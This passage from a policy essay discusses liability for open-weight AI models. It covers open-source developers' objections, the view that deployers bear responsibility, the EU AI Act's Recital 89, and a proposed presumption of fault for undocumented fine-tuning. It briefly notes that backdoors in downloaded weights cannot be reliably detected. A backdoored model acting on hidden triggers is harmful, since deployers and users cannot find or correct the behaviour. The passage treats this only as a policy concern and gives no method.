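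Open-source developers have reason to object to a broad version of this rule. They give their models away, so they may have no revenue to pay for insurance or damages, and they cannot control downloaded copies. A small developer who had to answer for every later use of a model would probably stop publishing. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, though their letter was not specifically about liability.

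Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, puts the responsibility on the business that deploys a system. He also argues that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, so people can fix them, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. His argument holds for many flaws in ordinary code but is less convincing for a backdoor, because people who can download the weights still have no reliable way to find one.

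The objection is strongest for faults that arise after release, since the developer in the example had no part in the fine-tuning and could not have prevented it. It is weaker for faults in training, because only the developer had the data. The AI Act makes a similar distinction in *Recital 89*, which exempts makers of free open-source components from duties towards the companies that use them, but does not exempt makers of general-purpose models.

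Any such rule requires proof of where the fault arose. If the fine-tuning firm kept no copy of its data and the host won't name the original model, the employer can't show which of them caused the leak. A court could presume that a company is at fault if it altered or rebranded a model and kept no record of what it did. This would put little burden on a volunteer who only publishes weights, and it would give the companies in the middle of the chain, which earn money from the model, a reason to keep records and pass them on.
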